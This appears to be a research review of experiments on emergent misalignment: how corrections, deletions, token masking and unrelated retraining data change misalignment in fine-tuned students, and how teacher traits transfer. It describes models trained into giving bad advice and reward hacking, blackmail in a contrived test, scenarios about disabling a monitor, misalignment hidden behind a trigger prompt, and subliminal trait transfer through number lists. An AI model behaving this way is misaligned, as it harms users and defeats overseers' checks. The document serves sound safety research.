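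To test for dilution, one arm replaced the removed rows with the same number of human answers to unrelated prompts. Its misalignment rate was 26.3 percent, almost the same as under deletion. Dilution therefore probably explains little of the difference, although the 95 percent interval for this comparison runs from 5.6 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) tried a third option, keeping all the bad rows but stopping the student from learning certain tokens in them. They used 6,849 rows of the same kind of bad medical advice and estimated how much training had raised the probability of each answer token. They then trained new students, excluding from the loss the 40 percent of tokens with the largest estimated increases.

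| Student | Full training: misalignment rate (%) | Random 40% of tokens masked (%) | Top 40% of tokens masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

No teacher supplied any text, so imported capability cannot explain these lower rates. In the Llama data, the top tokens included few medical terms but many words that expressed unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". A correction usually removes such words along with the false claim. Epifano's paraphrases had to preserve every claim, so they may have kept the false certainty, which would be consistent with their failure to help.

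However, Masud and Parvez ran each condition once, on small students. The top tokens also accounted for more of the loss than randomly chosen ones, so masking them made the students learn less from the bad answers overall. Masking therefore prevented much of the damage, whereas Epifano's corrections had to offset thousands of bad rows that stayed in the data.

### Answers about bicycles and pets

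The arms with unrelated prompts provide the clearest evidence against imported medical knowledge as the explanation. Adding the safety-instructed answers to the full mixture lowered the misalignment rate by 5.8 points, about 64 percent of the 9-point reduction from correcting the medical rows, but did not measurably improve medical answer quality. Advice about bicycles and pets cannot have taught the student medicine, so a large part of the reduction is possible without medical content.

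The result shows that a student can behave better on general questions while still giving bad medical advice. It does not cleanly separate conduct from ability, because the score for medical quality also depends partly on conduct. A student that knows the right treatment but recommends the wrong one gets a low score.

With the chosen medical rows deleted, the misalignment rate depended on who wrote the unrelated answers. It was 26.3 percent with the human answers, 21.8 percent with the rewriter's neutral answers and about 21 percent with its safety-instructed ones. The difference in rate between the human and neutral answers was statistically distinguishable under two of the three judge models, but not under GPT-4o.

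Epifano concludes that correct content is what matters. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the people who asked the questions had accepted the human answers as solutions. The rewriter's answers may have been more accurate or more complete. They may also have been examples of how a well-behaved assistant writes, which the student could copy without gaining new knowledge.

Instructing the rewriter to be careful and honest lowered the rate by only 0.85 points compared with the neutral instruction. The interval, from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 0.2, rules out a large effect. But the rewriter was already a safety-trained assistant and presumably wrote like one under either instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much its usual behavior contributed.

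### Larger doses and better-chosen rows

The more bad rows Epifano corrected, the lower the misalignment rate fell.

| Share of the bad rows corrected | Rows | Misalignment rate, rows chosen at random (%) | Misalignment rate, most harmful rows chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 685 | 24.8 | 22.3 |
| 25% | 1,712 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| 50% | about 3,425 | 14.1 | |

Each 100 corrections lowered the rate by about half a point up to the 25 percent dose, and by about a third of a point from there to 50 percent. Deletion left the rate between 26.3 and 28.4 percent at every dose, and deleting half the bad rows lowered it by only 2.2 points.

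A judge model picked the most harmful rows by reading them, for a few dollars. Epifano also tried methods that use the model's gradients to find the most influential rows, which took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU. The best of these methods predicted the effect of deletion well on the 10 groups of rows used to develop it (rank correlation 0.87) but not on 20 new groups (−0.05). The predicted outcome was also narrow, since 67 of the 71 misaligned answers used to measure it were responses to the question about gender roles.

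This failure does not contradict Paulo and colleagues, who compared the rows at the two ends of their ranking. Epifano's new groups were random samples that contained similar amounts of bad advice, so there was less difference between them to predict.

### Other students and other faults

Epifano repeated the 25 percent dose with a newer student, Gemma 4 12B, and with bad financial advice in place of bad medical advice.

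| Student and planted fault | Deleted, compared with untouched (points) | Corrected, compared with untouched (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, medical advice | −1.7 | −9.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, medical advice | −0.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial advice | −4.0 | −18.9 |

Correction beat deletion in all three settings. For Gemma, medical answer quality was also 10.8 points higher after correction than after deletion.

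In a further experiment, training Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of reward hacking, mixed with as many harmless ones, raised its score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples did not change the score. Replacing that quarter with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points compared with deletion, just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for success. Honest attempts at other tasks worked equally well.

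The misalignment rate on the 56 questions stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 percent in this experiment, even in the student that hacked most, so an evaluator relying on that rate would have missed the fault. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they tested eight models and 13 training datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours they showed.

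### Repairing a student after the damage

Corrections worked better after the harmful training had finished. OpenAI had already found that training on correct information can push a misaligned model back toward helpful behaviour. To compare different kinds of repair data, Epifano trained the untouched students for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples.

| Further training | Misalignment rate (%) | Medical answer quality (0–100) |
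|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | about 22 |
| Generic chat | 14.9 | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5 | 72.7 |
| Corrections of the bad rows | 2.4 | 75.0 |
| Original model, for comparison | 0.6 | 85.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored both columns. It grades medical answers more harshly than GPT-4o, so these quality scores are not comparable with the earlier ranges.

Generic chat restored about 38 of the 53 points of quality that corrections restored. The chat probably contained little medicine, so the student must still have had much of the knowledge it needed. In this experiment, training improved medical answers mostly by eliciting that knowledge. Correct answers to other medical prompts worked about as well as corrections of the bad rows, so the student did not need to see the right answer to each question it had learned to get wrong.

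Medical answers may have helped more than generic chat because the student had more to learn from them. At the start of the repair, its average loss per token was about 1.5 on both medical sets and 0.6 on the chat, which it could already predict fairly well. Students repaired with generic chat refused about twice as often as those repaired with corrections, so more frequent refusals do not explain the advantage of corrections.

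Differences in answer length can distort the results of such experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Epifano's design largely avoids this problem because the rewriter had to stay close to the original length and the chat answers matched the corrections in length.

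Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training, or whether prompts that resemble the bad data can still trigger the misalignment.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests missed

Epifano also gave standard multiple-choice tests to the original model and 17 of the trained students, including untouched, deleted and corrected ones. No student's score differed from the original model's by more than 0.31 points on MedQA, 0.60 points on PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) or 0.83 points on the clinical parts of MMLU. But the quality of the untouched students' written medical answers had fallen from 93.2 to between 36 and 40. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* similarly reports that models trained on planted medical misinformation spread more medical errors than clean models but matched them on common benchmarks.

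This may be because choosing an option is easier than producing an answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical exam questions and found that mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when they withheld the answer choices. A student that had lost some of its ability to recall facts might therefore still recognise the right answer in a list.

The repair experiment suggests instead that the students kept their knowledge but stopped using it in their advice. If they had lost the knowledge, 107 steps of training on other questions, let alone on generic chat, should not have restored it. The flat scores then suggest that neither the harmful training nor the corrections changed much of what the students knew, which counts against imported capability. But the scores barely measure how safely the students advise patients, so a study of corrections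 has to grade written answers too.

### Good data or good corrections

Epifano partly accepts the objection that the results show only the value of adding good data. Correct answers to new medical prompts gave some of the benefit during the original training and nearly all of it in the repair. Over six seeds, the misalignment rate with these answers was 3.8 points lower than with deletion and 5.1 points higher than with correction. The difference from correction was statistically distinguishable in the first three seeds but not in the next three, so the extra value of correcting the original prompts is uncertain.

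A developer who wants a safer student may not care much whether it improved from corrections of its own mistakes or from good answers in general, but the difference affects what an evaluator can conclude. If good answers to other prompts work nearly as well, correcting the student's particular mistakes was not the main reason it improved. Existing good answers might then replace a teacher's corrections, so any study that credits corrections should include an arm trained on such answers.

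### What three seeds can detect

Many of the smaller comparisons are too uncertain to interpret. The published intervals fit a standard test on three paired differences, for which the 95 percent interval is

$$\bar d \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \bar d \pm 2.5\,s$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference between two arms, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across seeds. If $s$ is 2 points, two arms must differ by about 5 points for the test to distinguish them. Corrections and generic chat differed by 12.5 points in the repair experiment, with an interval from 5.8 to 19.2, so that result is fairly secure. The 1.7-point effect of deleting a quarter of the bad rows could be real or noise.

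Epifano also called two arms equivalent if the interval for their difference stayed within 4.5 points in either direction, half the size of the main effect. Some intervals were much narrower, including those for the safety instruction and for the two medical sets in the repair experiment. In other cases, arms called equivalent could still differ by enough to matter to a developer.

### The missing teacher comparison

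Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote all of the rewriter's corrections. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), dates from July 2026 and describes it as a fast, inexpensive model. The student's family dates from 2024, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The rewriter was thus much newer than the student and probably more capable, but no arm used a stronger or weaker rewriter for comparison.

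The dataset's own good answers are the closest comparison to using a second teacher. According to Rao and colleagues, Claude or GPT-4o wrote the dataset, so these answers came from an older model than the rewriter, and they worked about as well as the rewriter's. This is only weak evidence that the rewriter's extra ability was unimportant, because the two sets of answers may also have differed in length and style, and both writers may have known more medicine than the student.

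The rank-1 adapter also limits the conclusion. It had so little room for new facts that the experiment could have missed a transfer of knowledge that would occur if all the student's weights were trained. Repeating the main arms with full fine-tuning would test this.

The most useful extra arm would have the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write the corrections. Its medical answers scored 93.2 before the harmful training, so it could probably write correct answers to most of the prompts. If its corrections also brought the misalignment rate down to about 19.5 percent, the student would not have needed a stronger teacher.

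## Comparing with training data that carries no values

Further training can raise a model's alignment score even if the training data contain nothing about right and wrong. An evaluator can measure this effect by training a matched student on facts or skills with no moral content, such as arithmetic or counting the words in a paragraph. If this control student's score rises as much as that of the student trained on corrections, the gain is not evidence that the corrections taught values.

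Suppose training on fever corrections raises a student's safety score from 60 to 80, and training the same student on arithmetic raises it to 72. Then only 8 of the 20 points depend on what the corrections contain. Those 8 points could still come from medical knowledge. Another control student, trained on medical facts without advice, would show how many do.

### Repairing misaligned models with unrelated data

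Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, made three models misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow data: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, or answers that express unpopular tastes in art. They then fine-tuned each model again on 2,000 examples of one kind:

- correct financial advice
- correct medical advice
- general-knowledge questions from MMLU
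- recognition of the model's own text, where the model saw two summaries of an article, one its own and one by Claude, and had to answer 1 or 2

Their misalignment score is the average of four rates: wrong answers on TruthfulQA, misaligned answers to eight open questions, and bad choices in each of two staged scenarios, one about disabling a monitor and one about framing a colleague.

GPT-4.1 had been trained on the unpopular tastes, which cause broad misalignment although nothing in them is harmful. Each of the four kinds of data cut its average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. A researcher who had tried only the medical advice could have credited it with a fall of more than 0.4, but training the model to answer 1 or 2 reduced misalignment nearly as much. Each of those answers carries at most one bit, so all 2,000 carry at most 250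 bytes. That is too little to teach the good behaviour, so it must still have been in the model.

The remaining difference between the four results is not very informative. Training on text recognition left a TruthfulQA error of 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the other data. That gap alone, divided by four, is about 0.03, which accounts for the whole spread between the averages, and TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge. All four results were also close to the original model's score, so real differences between them would be hard to see. Smaller doses would allow a better comparison.

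The kind of data mattered more for the two open models. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, both sets of correct advice brought misalignment back to nearly its original level after every kind of harmful training, and text recognition worked least well. On ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, correct advice again worked best, though less well than on Qwen, and text recognition worked better than MMLU.

Correct advice carries values, however, because it shows an assistant looking after the user's interests. It also supplies facts, and its answers are much longer than a single digit. Any of these differences could explain its lead. MMLU is closer to value-free, but an evaluator should first remove its questions on moral disputes and moral scenarios.

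Other studies also found that the data used to repair a model need not match the data that misaligned it, though some found that certain kinds of data work better than others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models on one task and topic at a time, then retrained them on good answers from each of 12 combinations of task and topic. Most combinations, including those with summaries, brought misalignment close to zero. In Epifano's repair experiment, by contrast, generic chat reduced misalignment only about half as much as medical corrections did.

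### Whether the repair restores lost skills

Tagade and colleagues suggest that retraining repairs a model when it restores a skill that the harmful training damaged. They tested this on Qwen with a word-counting task, in which the model reads a summary and answers with its word count.

| Harmful training data | Word counting after the harmful training | Misalignment after word-count training |
|---|---|---|
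| Unpopular tastes in art | Much worse | Partly reversed |
| Risky financial advice | Slightly worse | Reversed |
| Bad medical advice | Better | Unchanged |

Word-count training helped only where word counting had suffered, which fits the claim that restoring a skill is necessary. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one model and three datasets that differ in much more than their effect on counting. If word-count training failed on one of the three for an unrelated reason, there was a one in three chance that it would be the dataset where the claim predicted failure.

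The sizes also fit poorly, because the model that had lost only a little counting skill recovered a great deal. Tagade and colleagues suggest that word-count training also restored other skills in that model. That may be true, but an explanation that can rely on unmeasured skills is hard to refute. A stronger test would deliberately damage word counting in the model trained on bad medical advice, then check whether word-count training reduces its misalignment.

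Domingues and colleagues provide evidence against the broad claim that lost ability causes the misalignment. Across their fine-tuned models, changes in general capability correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, with absolute correlations of at most 0.27. Training on wrong maths answers lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 22.6 points, but the models' misalignment rate on the eight open questions was 0.00. Deception did rise on a separate test. These results do not rule out a role for narrower skills that the capability tests missed.

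### The same data before the harmful training

Tagade and colleagues also reversed the order, training on the benign data first and the harmful data second. In this order, the benign datasets were no longer interchangeable. On GPT-4.1, each lowered average misalignment after the harmful training, but only text recognition lowered all four rates. Training on correct advice increased TruthfulQA errors but reduced attempts to disable the monitor, while training on MMLU had the opposite effects.

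After training on risky financial advice, Qwen was more misaligned if it had first learned correct financial or medical advice than if it had no such preparation. Text recognition gave the best protection in most cases, though correct medical advice protected Seed better when the harmful data were financial.

Tagade and colleagues conclude that repair works through general capability, while protection requires strengthening the model's sense of its own identity. Their results more strongly support the claim that a dataset's effect depends on the state of the model being trained. A student in a study of ordinary corrections has no recent damage to undo, so value-free data may do much less for it than for the misaligned GPT-4.1 in the repair experiments. The evaluator therefore has to train the control from a copy of the same student that receives the corrections.

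### How answer length distorted a realignment result

The rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues traced largely to longer safe answers came in the second of three training phases. They trained the model on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky answers again. In their first runs, the recovered model stayed aligned through the third phase, as if the safe training had protected it.

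The model still realigned when each safe answer was about as long as the risky answer to the same question, but the next round of risky training misaligned it again. The paper gives no table comparing these results with those from the unmatched answers, so its evidence is clearer on how long the recovery lasted than on how fast it came.

Length can also distort the test. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training on response style made a model's answers about ten times shorter, and a detector found fewer disclosures in them. Asking for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters reproduced most of that gap. Length could therefore explain most of the gap, but this doesn't prove that it did. An evaluator can likewise ask the corrected student and the control student for answers of equal length and check whether their scores still differ.

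### Matching length, format and training tokens

Two arms with the same number of examples can still change the student by different amounts. The SFT loss adds up over tokens, so a dataset's total effect depends on the number of examples, the length of the answers and how much probability the student gives their tokens. Format affects this probability, since a student that usually writes paragraphs gives bullet points a low one.

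Suppose a study has 2,000 corrections averaging 150 tokens each, or 300,000 training tokens. A set of 2,000 word-counting examples has only about 2,000 training tokens, because each answer is a single number. Matching the token count would take 300,000 counting examples and, at the same batch size, 150 times as many training steps. Many training programs average the loss over the tokens in a batch, so longer answers don't produce larger steps. But a one-number answer then puts all its weight on a single token.

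Tagade and colleagues matched the datasets by number of examples, not by number of tokens. Text recognition examples contain few tokens, so their poor result on Qwen might reflect too little training signal rather than the wrong content. On GPT-4.1, those few tokens were evidently enough.

A control with prose answers is easier to match to the corrections. The evaluator could use explanations of how bicycle gears or tides work, keep each one within, say, 10 percent of the length of a correction, and copy the corrections' mix of lists and paragraphs. Training on the two datasets should use the same batch size, number of steps and learning rates, and the student's average loss before training should be similar on both.

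But a control written in prose still contains some of what it is meant to exclude. A friendly, careful explanation of tides shows how a well-behaved assistant talks, even if it has no moral content. A study therefore benefits from using both a prose control matched in length and tokens and a bare-answer control matched in training steps. If only the prose control raises the alignment score, the cause may be either the assistant's manner or the larger number of tokens. Training longer on bare answers can help tell which.

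### Restored capability, default persona or dilution

When value-free data repair a model, one possible reason is that they restore its capability. Another is that they return the model to its default persona, the helpful character that post-training gave it. On this account, harmful training makes another character more active, and almost any ordinary assistant data can bring the default back. A simpler explanation is dilution, which means that further training on any data weakens the effect of the harmful examples.

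Several results support the persona account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters and increases in misaligned versions of the model. OpenAI also retrained a version that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment in 35 steps, and training it on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent. The health-trained model still wrote insecure code more often than the code-trained one, so its general conduct had recovered further than its coding. This is hard to explain if the repair depended on restoring the damaged skill.

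In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small set of persona-related directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have interfered with the training more generally.

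The text-recognition result fits the persona account less well than it first appears to. The summaries that the model learned to recognise as its own were written by its misaligned version, so the training did not show it how it wrote before it became misaligned.

Some evidence suggests that dilution is not the whole explanation. When Tagade and colleagues kept the text-recognition format but assigned the labels at random, misalignment rose on Qwen and Seed instead of falling. Half of the random labels were wrong, though, so this training may itself have done harm. Word counting provides clearer evidence, because more training on correct answers did not reduce misalignment in the model trained on bad medical advice. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on 800 of the same harmful answers that had misaligned them, but trained them to match the original model's probabilities for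 each next token instead of reproducing the text. Misalignment fell from 75.3 to 3.3 percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 70.1 to 0.4 percent on Qwen3-14B, without any harmless text to dilute the harmful text.

### A comparison that would separate them

An experiment could separate the three explanations by retraining copies of one misaligned model on datasets that each supply a different ingredient. The datasets would match as closely as possible in number of answer tokens and starting loss.

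| Data for retraining | If restored capability is the cause | If the default persona is the cause | If dilution is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare correct answers that exercise a damaged skill | Misalignment falls | Little change | Misalignment falls |
| The original model's everyday chat, on topics where its skills are intact | Little change | Misalignment falls | Misalignment falls |
| Arbitrary pairs of invented words | Little change | Little change | Misalignment falls |

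Training on the invented words gives the model something to learn without restoring a skill or showing how an assistant behaves. If this training lowers misalignment by 10 points and training on everyday chat lowers it by 30, dilution can account for 10 points and the persona for about 20. There may well be more than one cause.

To check that each dataset had its intended effect, the evaluator should test the damaged skill before and after retraining. To test the persona, Tagade and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times and counted how many answers named the right model or developer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to measure how far the model has moved from its default character.

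Every arm also needs testing on prompts that resemble the harmful data, because retraining can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary assistant answers. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but about ten times as many (0.41 percent) when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The difference was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. With 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time with the Python prompt.

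## Tracing a trait to the teacher that wrote the answers

Corrections can also pass on the teacher's own habits, which are neither the values the developer wanted to teach nor useful skills. For example, if a model that corrects answers about infant fever also tends to doubt the date a user gives, the student may learn to doubt it too. Similarly, a cautious teacher could raise its student's score on a safety test, whatever the corrections were about. An evaluator who attributed that gain to the content of the corrections would be wrong, even if the student's abilities had not changed.

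In June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described a way to trace such habits, which it calls post-training diffing. The method starts with two training pipelines, one whose finished model has a trait and one whose finished model lacks it. The researchers then exchange parts of the pipelines until the trait appears or disappears. Gemini 3 Flash was the model with the traits, and Olmo 3 was the model without them. The team studied three traits:

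- Date confusion, where the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a judge model counts how often the model expresses doubt.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it. The judge counts how often the model takes the opportunity.
- Negative emotion, when a tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. The judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

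### The same prompts with different teachers

The experiment had four steps:

1. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and kept them fixed.
2. It collected four sets of answers to these prompts. One was the set of answers already in the Olmo data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three.
3. It trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately and ran the three tests on the resulting students. It also tested the three teachers that had written new answers.
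4. For the traits that depended on the teacher, it mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's, first at random and then by kind of prompt.

If a trait persists under every teacher, it probably comes from pretraining, or from prompts that let the student fall back on what it learned during pretraining. If the trait appears with one teacher's answers but not with another's, the answers must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the arms.

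Date confusion and blackmail both depended on the teacher. They persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it trained on the Olmo data. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores moved toward their teachers' scores but matched them only loosely. Students were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more often. Olmo is an imperfect reference for blackmail because it almost never notices the opportunity.

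Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining seems to matter too, because the Gemini student showed more negative emotion than an Olmo model trained on the same Olmo data. An evaluator who swapped teachers would therefore have ruled out the teacher as the main cause of this trait but learned little else about it.

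### Finding the answers responsible

If every answer contributed equally to a trait, a student trained on a random mixture would score about

$$s(p) = p\,s_{\text{Gemini}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{Olmo}}$$

where $p$ is the share of Gemini answers, and $s_{\text{Gemini}}$ and $s_{\text{Olmo}}$ are the scores after training on one set alone. Date confusion increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer Gemini answers than the formula predicts.

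The team then guessed which prompts mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. According to the formula, Gemini's answers to those prompts should account for about 7 percent of the difference in date confusion, but they were enough to produce the trait.

| Answers to the 734 prompts involving dates | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
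| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo's | Absent |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini's | Present |

Blackmail showed the same pattern for the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved roleplay. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that the student learned this readiness from the roleplay answers. But almost every subset the team tried affected blackmail, including 89 prompts from a safety dataset that at least one of the models had refused. Roleplay may therefore be only one of several sources of the behaviour.

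### Why replacing answers is more informative than removing them

After the team dropped the date prompts from the Gemini set, the student still trained on 9,266 other Gemini answers. The set no longer included examples of how to handle dates, and the student apparently handled them in a way that fitted the other answers. A researcher who had only dropped the prompts might have concluded that the date answers were irrelevant.

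Replacing the teacher's answers keeps the prompts the same, which preserves the mix of topics and the number of examples. It also changes the student more than deletion does, which makes an effect easier to detect. Replacement works for any share of the data, whereas deleting most of a dataset leaves so few examples that the student may overfit to them. The team compares the method with activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with activity from another prompt instead of setting it to zero.

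However, a replacement both removes Gemini's answers about dates and adds answers that treat dates normally. The last row of the table shows that the student could acquire date confusion without the 734 prompts, although Google DeepMind calls them both sufficient and necessary for it. The third row shows only that 734 normal answers can override the influence of the other 9,266. Epifano's corrections may have outperformed deletion for a similar reason, since they gave the student good examples instead of just removing answers.

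In an equivalent experiment on corrections, two teachers would correct the same drafts, and the evaluator would then swap their corrections one topic at a time. The evaluator should first test both teachers for the trait, because the swap will not reveal it if both teachers have it.

### How poorly filtering works

In July 2026 experiments, Rosser and Lee found that deleting training examples often fails even when researchers have good tools for choosing which ones to delete. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its SFT data and studied seven behaviours that became more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by estimated influence, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again.

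For nearly every behaviour, removing the highest-ranked 10 percent of examples worked no better than removing random examples, regardless of the ranking method. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing the highest-ranked 10 percent did not reduce how often the model produced "your feelings are valid".

The ranking tools did help on a mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chat. Even a probe that takes little compute (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) found 76 percent of the bad examples, and removing what it flagged cut the misalignment rate by more than four fifths. Filtering worked there because the fault came from a known, separate set of examples.

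Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours belong to an assistant persona that the model had mostly learned before SFT, so that almost any assistant data brings it out. Training on coding problems alone also produced liberal leanings and both-sides framing, which supports this. Refusal was the exception, because coding problems did not increase it. Filtering reduced refusal, and adding the refusal-related examples to the coding data brought it back.

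The experiment used a scaled-down imitation of Olmo's real training. Only 49 percent of the resulting model's answers passed a check for usable assistant behaviour, compared with 98 percent for the released model. The filtering was somewhat more effective when part of it was repeated on a model from an earlier stage of training, which fits the persona explanation. Even so, an evaluator can't count on removing a teacher's habit by deleting the corrections that visibly show it, and the teacher may still be the source if the habit remains.

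### Subliminal learning

A student can even acquire a teacher's preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, for example by adding 30 random three-digit numbers to a list that starts with 998, 799 and 388. The researchers filter out anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student on the lists with ordinary SFT. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal than a control student trained on lists from a teacher without the system prompt.

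The effect is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's preference amounts to a small change $\Delta_T$ in those weights. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

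$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly toward it, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and the argument doesn't apply.

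A shared base model is not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia and OLMo models on number lists while varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the training runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median rise in those runs (points) |
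|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Traits therefore did transfer between different models. The effect was usually tiny, but the largest rise in the bottom row was 61 points. The strongest cases often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

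Part of the signal was simply how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies and used them to draw numbers at random for artificial lists. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in the Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, so the frequencies cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect is also unreliable. When Morgulis and Hewitt tried the system-prompt version on four models, it produced a meaningful preference in only one.

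### Whether subliminal learning explains the Gemini results

Google DeepMind argues that simple copying of hidden traits does not explain the transfer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, yet the traits passed from one to the other. The team also thinks simple copying fits poorly with students that were less confused about dates than their teachers but more inclined to blackmail.

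The first argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between models with different starting weights. But most of the effects were small, and the results for dates provide a better argument. If a faint signal in all of Gemini's writing had caused the confusion, it should not have mattered much which 734 answers the team exchanged. Exchanging the answers about dates mattered far more than exchanging others, which suggests that the student learned the habit from the content of those answers.

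The case is less clear for blackmail because so many unrelated subsets affected it. The team considers the possibility that the student infers from all its training data what sort of assistant would have written it, and adopts that assistant's other traits. The differences among the three traits count against a simple version of this idea, in which the student learns a single quality of being like Gemini.

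### Habits that pass through correct answers

Corrections usually consist of ordinary prose, and teacher and student often come from different developers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested transfer under those conditions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm when it stood in the way of a goal, and another copy to avoid such risks. These two teachers and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which concerned safety, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers. They trained three smaller students from other model lines on each teacher's answers. ManagerBench then measured how often the students avoided harm at a cost to their goal. The results for two of the students were:

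| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance (%) | Accuracy on held-out science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 59 | 56 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28 | 64 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 45 | 62 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 52 | 64 |

Harm avoidance differed by 24 to 28 points between students with nearly equal accuracy. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher show an alignment gain by the usual test, which compares conduct at equal ability, yet no training answer contained anything about avoiding harm. Flat ability scores are therefore not enough to show that the content of the corrections taught the student to behave well. The value-free control can help if the same teacher writes its answers, because any general habit of the teacher will then be present in both arms.

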